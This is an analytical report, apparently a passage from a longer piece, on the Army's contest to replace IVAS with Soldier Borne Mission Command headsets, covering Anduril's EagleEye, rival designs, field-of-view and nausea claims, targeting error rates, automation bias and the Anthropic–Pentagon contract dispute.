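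The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that wants to choose a country's wars. It is weaker against one that declines to sell for a particular purpose, as companies in a democracy are usually free to do, and weakest where legislators have not yet written any rules. The gap is narrower for a headset than for a language model, because the Army has said openly what the headset is for. The objection in the 2019 letter still applies to Meta's engineers, because many of them developed the headset's optics for consumer glasses.

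### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and loosened its terms for national security users. It still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", which tested how much influence a willing supplier has.

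In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to reconstruct what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Emails that a court released in July confirmed that the two sides had been fighting over limits on use, not access (Constantin, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, 2026).

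Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts reached conflicting results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process (CNN, quoted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation made under the other power by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

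The fear has some basis because a developer controls how its model behaves, but any software supplier could alter its product, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in the contract. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors, including Anduril, from using it in defense work.

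## EagleEye and the contest to replace IVAS, September 2025 to December 2026

In September 2025 the Army chose two companies to build prototypes for Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), the successor to IVAS. Rivet, a startup partly funded by the data company Palantir, won an agreement worth $195 million, and Anduril won one worth $159 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command*. Elbit Systems of America announced a third, worth $120.5 million, in a March 2026 release carried by Soldier Systems Daily as *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract* (2026). The three agreements total almost $475 million, about as much as the Army promised Microsoft for its first prototypes in 2018, but this time the Army can compare rival designs.

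The Army called SBMC a "fight first" system and treated training as a bonus. It wanted equipment that soldiers on foot could use day and night, in units up to company size, and that worked with the Android map software they already carried. It also asked firms how they would prevent nausea.

### The rival designs

Rivet's chief executive, David Marra, used to run the Microsoft team that held the IVAS contract. UploadVR described his new product, the Hard Spec, as a thick pair of glasses with a cable running around the soldier's existing helmet. According to Defense One (2025), the soldier carries a small computer, and the glasses offer night vision and maps. Marra told Breaking Defense that soldiers had tried the system in operational conditions and that it "exceeds the Army's requirements". Terrill (2026) reported in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*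 that Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026. Marra wants a soldier to speak to an AI agent, which would then direct robots and drones.

Elbit America took the name Twenty-Six Defense in September 2026. It already makes one of the Army's Enhanced Night Vision Goggles, so it started with night-vision experience that Microsoft had lacked. In October it unveiled Primex, a headset that merges low-light and thermal images and adds computer graphics (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*). Its research director had described the company's SBMC work in similar terms in August, saying a soldier could use a drone's picture to see "what is going on behind a house".

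L3Harris, another maker of night vision goggles, took a more cautious approach, connecting its existing tube goggle to Lattice, Anduril's software for merging sensor data. It planned to have a prototype ready for an Army exercise in summer 2026, Janes reported. L3Harris holds none of the three SBMC hardware awards, but its goggle is a useful comparison for the winners' designs. Soldiers liked the navigation and coordination that IVAS gave them but disliked its night vision, so if a tube goggle can display enough of the same data, the Army has less reason to replace the tubes.

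Anduril is competing to make the headset and also supplies the software that the competing headsets will use. The old IVAS contract became SBMC-Architecture (SBMC-A), which covers software and integration, and Anduril leads that work with Palantir, L3Harris and other partners. *Anduril Awarded Contract to Redefine the Future of Mixed Reality*, a September 2025 Anduril release reposted by Soldier Systems Daily, describes SBMC-A as an open platform that connects the displays and body-worn computers. Rivet and Twenty-Six Defense therefore depend on Anduril, their rival, to make their headsets work well with the Army's software.

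Luckey says he wants the hardware to be as "vendor-agnostic" as the software. He told reporters there would probably be "dozens" of SBMC headsets, and that companies adapting commercial devices would make most of those the Army buys over the next ten years, according to Defense One. A month later he said Anduril's own Army version had the clearest path to an order of hundreds of thousands of units. Both could be true if Anduril expects the software to be the more lasting business. In October 2026 the Army also gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand Next Generation Command and Control, the wider command network to which Luckey wants to connect the headsets (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*). Anduril would profit from the spread of headsets even if another company made them, which gives it some reason to treat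 rivals fairly, though the Army would still need to check that it does.

### Two products called EagleEye

Anduril uses the name EagleEye for both its Army prototype and a helmet it is developing with its own money. It unveiled four versions of EagleEye in October 2025. Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program* reported that Luckey called the SBMC version the "primary variant" and said the other three fell outside the program's requirements. The Army version used light Oakley glasses. Another version enclosed the whole face in armor and used passthrough, which showed the wearer the surroundings on a screen. UploadVR's *Anduril Reveals EagleEye Military XR Headset Design & Interface Clips* compared it to a motorbike helmet.

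By May 2026 Anduril was also using the name EagleEye in a narrower sense. Grant Hartanov of Anduril said the company hoped the Army would "eventually" adopt EagleEye but was committed to delivering SBMC in the meantime. Anduril intended to offer the EagleEye helmet to special operations forces first. It had moved the battery into the soldier's armored chest plate to take weight off the head (Nieberg 2026, *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate*). Yet the head of Anduril's Australian subsidiary had told Majumdar (*Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*) that the EagleEye helmet was designed to meet the SBMC requirements and that the Army would test it in 2026.

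Army Rangers tried only the glasses that summer, so their trial is not evidence that the Army has tested the chest-plate battery or the helmet's advertised 90-degree field of view.

### The Army glasses and their replacement at night

Anduril's first Army prototype, which it calls phase one, consists of glasses, a sensor bar, a small computer, a battery and a controller, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program*. Anduril developed the glasses with Meta and Oakley's military brand. By day the soldier looks through clear lenses that also display information. The bar holds low-light and thermal sensors and stays folded away until dark, when the soldier lowers it over the glasses.

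Quay Barnett, who manages Anduril's soldier equipment business, said the heads-up display weighs about 110 grams. His figure appears to cover only the glasses, which need the sensor bar to provide night vision. It is therefore not comparable to the weight of a standard two-tube night-vision goggle, the PVS-31A, which L3Harris' *AN/PVS-31A* (2025) puts at just under 450 grams with its battery.

Anduril decided that this arrangement was good enough for testing the display and the rest of the system but was not "the right solution for nighttime use". Barnett explained the decision mainly by saying that the replacement would weigh less, sit closer to the eye and give a sharper, wider picture.

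The Army has approved a different design for phase two. It uses digital night vision with 4K screens close to the eyes, and can show the same markers and maps at night as the glasses show by day. If "4K" means 3,840 pixels across and the picture spans 68 degrees, each degree gets about 56 pixels, close to the limit of normal eyesight. In starlight, however, the camera will probably capture less detail than the screen can show. The soldier must also rely on the camera picture instead of the clear view through the daytime glasses.

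In September 2025 Luckey claimed to have solved the nausea that soldiers reported with IVAS. He called himself "the world's best head-mounted display designer" and said that "nobody is getting sick" in EagleEye hardware. He said he had learned at Oculus how to avoid the conflict between eyes and inner ears that makes people ill. He made an exception for roller-coaster programs and simulators that spin the user around.

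Luckey's experience is relevant, and good consumer headsets show that a screen in front of the eyes need not make people sick. But people usually play games indoors and can stop when they like, while soldiers run, ride in vehicles and may wear the device through a three-day mission. The important test is of phase two, at night, over several hours. Daytime results from the phase-one glasses would not settle whether the headset makes soldiers sick, because wearers of those glasses see the real world directly.

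### How much wider is the night view?

Barnett said the phase-two displays would widen the field of view by "about 70%" compared with current night vision. Anduril has advertised an 84-degree field of view for EagleEye's digital night vision. Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye’s Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging* reproduced the company's published comparison with the PVS-31 goggle. L3Harris lists the current version of that goggle at 40 degrees, plus or minus two. An 84-degree view would be 110% wider than 40 degrees, while a 70% increase would give 68 degrees.

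The most likely explanation is that the two claims refer to different measurements. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* says the increase of almost 70% is horizontal. A rectangular picture about 68 degrees wide could measure 84 degrees from corner to corner, whereas a goggle's circular picture is equally wide in every direction. Anduril did not say in which direction it measured the 84 degrees, and the figure may be for another version of EagleEye.

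Either figure would be a real improvement on a standard goggle, but a wide night view is not new. The first IVAS versions covered 70 degrees, and soldiers still saw poorly with them. L3Harris sells a panoramic tube goggle that covers 97 degrees. Anduril's design would be more useful than the L3Harris goggle mainly if it could add reliable information to the picture without degrading it.

### From a drone's camera to a strike

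Suppose a squad leader is looking for artillery that is shelling a road. The squad leader marks an area in the headset, and a drone flies there to search. Software examines the drone's pictures and labels a shape under some trees as a likely artillery piece. Lattice puts a marker in the squad leader's view and on the map at headquarters. The system then recommends a strike and a weapon that could reach the target. The squad leader checks the picture and sends the request up the chain of command, where an officer approves or refuses it.

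Anduril reported in 2025 that it had already carried out the first step with older hardware. It said soldiers using an IVAS 1.2 headset connected to Lattice could control drones from more than three kilometers away without a dedicated drone pilot. The link was a line-of-sight radio, which a hill or a building can block. Anduril said it had by then used the SBMC-A software in four exercises with soldiers. *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Army is using about 400 of the version 1.2 headsets to inform the new design. At Camp Beauregard, Louisiana, a soldier of the 10th Mountain Division used a stand-in for the SBMC system to communicate with others in the unit.

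There is less public evidence for the later steps. Anduril's October 2025 videos show red and blue boxes around people, outlines of bodies behind walls, and a soldier calling in a drone strike. UploadVR identified all of them as mockups. They show what Anduril wants to build, but they don't show how often the software would label an artillery piece correctly.

Barnett said in August 2026 that Anduril was paying for its own work on voice control and on sensors that the Army had not requested. He also saw promise in "frontier models being body worn", meaning that soldiers would carry the most advanced AI models with them. Anduril cannot use Anthropic's Claude for this while the Pentagon bars contractors from using it in defense work. The largest language models also need the computing power of a data center, so a soldier needs either a radio link to one or a much smaller model that can run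 on battery power.

Enemies jam radios, so some functions have to work without a link. Night vision is the clearest case, because a soldier cannot wait for a distant computer to return each image. The compass, stored maps, basic controls and any voice commands needed under fire should also run on the soldier's own equipment. Markers from distant sensors cannot update without a connection, so the display should show how old each one is, since a vehicle that was behind a building five minutes ago may have moved.

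### Overload, mistakes and hacking

Jonathan Wong of RAND, a research organization, has raised the problem of attention overload. A soldier watching a drone's video may miss a person in a doorway, even when the soldier is looking up and both are in the same field of view.

Anduril has responded by simplifying the interface. Barnett said a short press of a button brings up essential information, a long press brings up more, and releasing it clears the view. Some tasks that used to take 21 clicks now take two. Hartanov said EagleEye users could also switch everything off. These changes fix a fault in IVAS, whose buttons Barnett called "not good", but they mostly reduce the work of finding information. Soldiers still have to decide which of twenty markers deserves attention, and a soldier absorbed in the display may not think to turn it off. The Army could measure the effect by having the same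 squads search and shoot with and without the overlays, as it did with IVAS in 2022.

False identification is a harder problem because real targets are rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vehicles, 10 are artillery pieces. If the software recognizes 95% of the artillery and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, it will flag nine or ten artillery pieces and about 50 other vehicles, so only about one warning in six will be correct.

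Anduril combines several sensors, which can greatly reduce false alarms. If two sensors made mistakes independently and the software required both to agree, the false alarms in this example would fall to two or three, and almost four in five warnings would be correct. But sensors often make the same mistakes. A heated decoy, for example, may fool both normal and thermal cameras. Luckey also emphasizes tracking friendly forces "to make sure you're not shooting at your own people". This protects soldiers whose equipment is transmitting its position, but not civilians, who carry no such equipment.

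The officer who approves a strike is supposed to catch the remaining errors. But people tend to trust a machine's suggestions too much, especially when they are tired or rushed. Researchers call this automation bias, and Lauren Kahn's chapter in *Human Machine War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie) covers how to combat it on the battlefield. If the officer sees only the same marker and recommendation as the soldier, the second approval adds little. The approval is a stronger safeguard if the officer can see the original images, the software's level of confidence and what else the object might be.

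Luckey has promoted EagleEye as "a new teammate" rather than a tool, an unfortunate description of software whose suggestions soldiers need to question. Requiring human approval is the obvious safeguard against undue trust, but its value depends on how often officers reject bad recommendations. The Army could test this by deliberately including some.

A hacker who inserted a false marker could mislead every soldier who received it. Anduril emphasizes that Lattice uses a mesh network, in which data can take another route when one radio fails. Defense Advancement's *AI-Powered Helmet System Unveiled for Warfighter Command & Control* repeats Anduril's claim that this keeps command working when links are weak or blocked. A mesh helps against jamming and broken equipment, but it does not by itself stop an enemy who has captured a working headset or broken into a supplier's software, and it may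 spread the false data further.

Anduril says it has cut the time it takes to send new software to devices from two days to 15 minutes. This could help it fix security flaws quickly, but a malicious update could spread just as fast. SBMC-A had 14 industry partners by September 2025, with outside developers adding features, and an attacker could try to get in through any of them. The Army needs to restrict what each headset and supplier can change, and be able to cut off a lost device immediately.

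### The 2026 test and what comes next

Soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried Anduril's phase-one equipment at the company's test site in Seattle in early August 2026. Barnett told reporters on 17 August that Anduril had "already delivered phase one systems". The company corrected this the same evening, saying it still owned the prototypes and had not formally delivered them under the contract. Anduril was waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers, and no results from the trial were published.

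The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the system works. It took place at the manufacturer's own site, with equipment the manufacturer had already decided to replace for night use. It may still have helped Anduril's designers, which was its stated purpose.

The next deliveries should be more informative. Barnett spoke of "several hundred" phase-two systems, but Anduril later said there would be 170 prototypes and that the total would reach hundreds only with early production units for testing. The Army is due to begin testing in late January or early February 2027. Barnett said it could choose among the competitors and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, though this is Anduril's estimate and not an Army commitment.

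GAO faulted the Army for putting IVAS into production with "limited evidence from testing in an operational environment". For SBMC, the Army plans continuous assessments in which brigades use the equipment and report problems. GAO regards this as good practice. But the Army also asked soldiers for their opinions of IVAS, and it never set a pass mark. The Army could avoid that mistake by setting limits for sickness, missed targets and night performance before the 2027 tests begin. Anduril says it has already built enough factory capacity to make thousands of sets.
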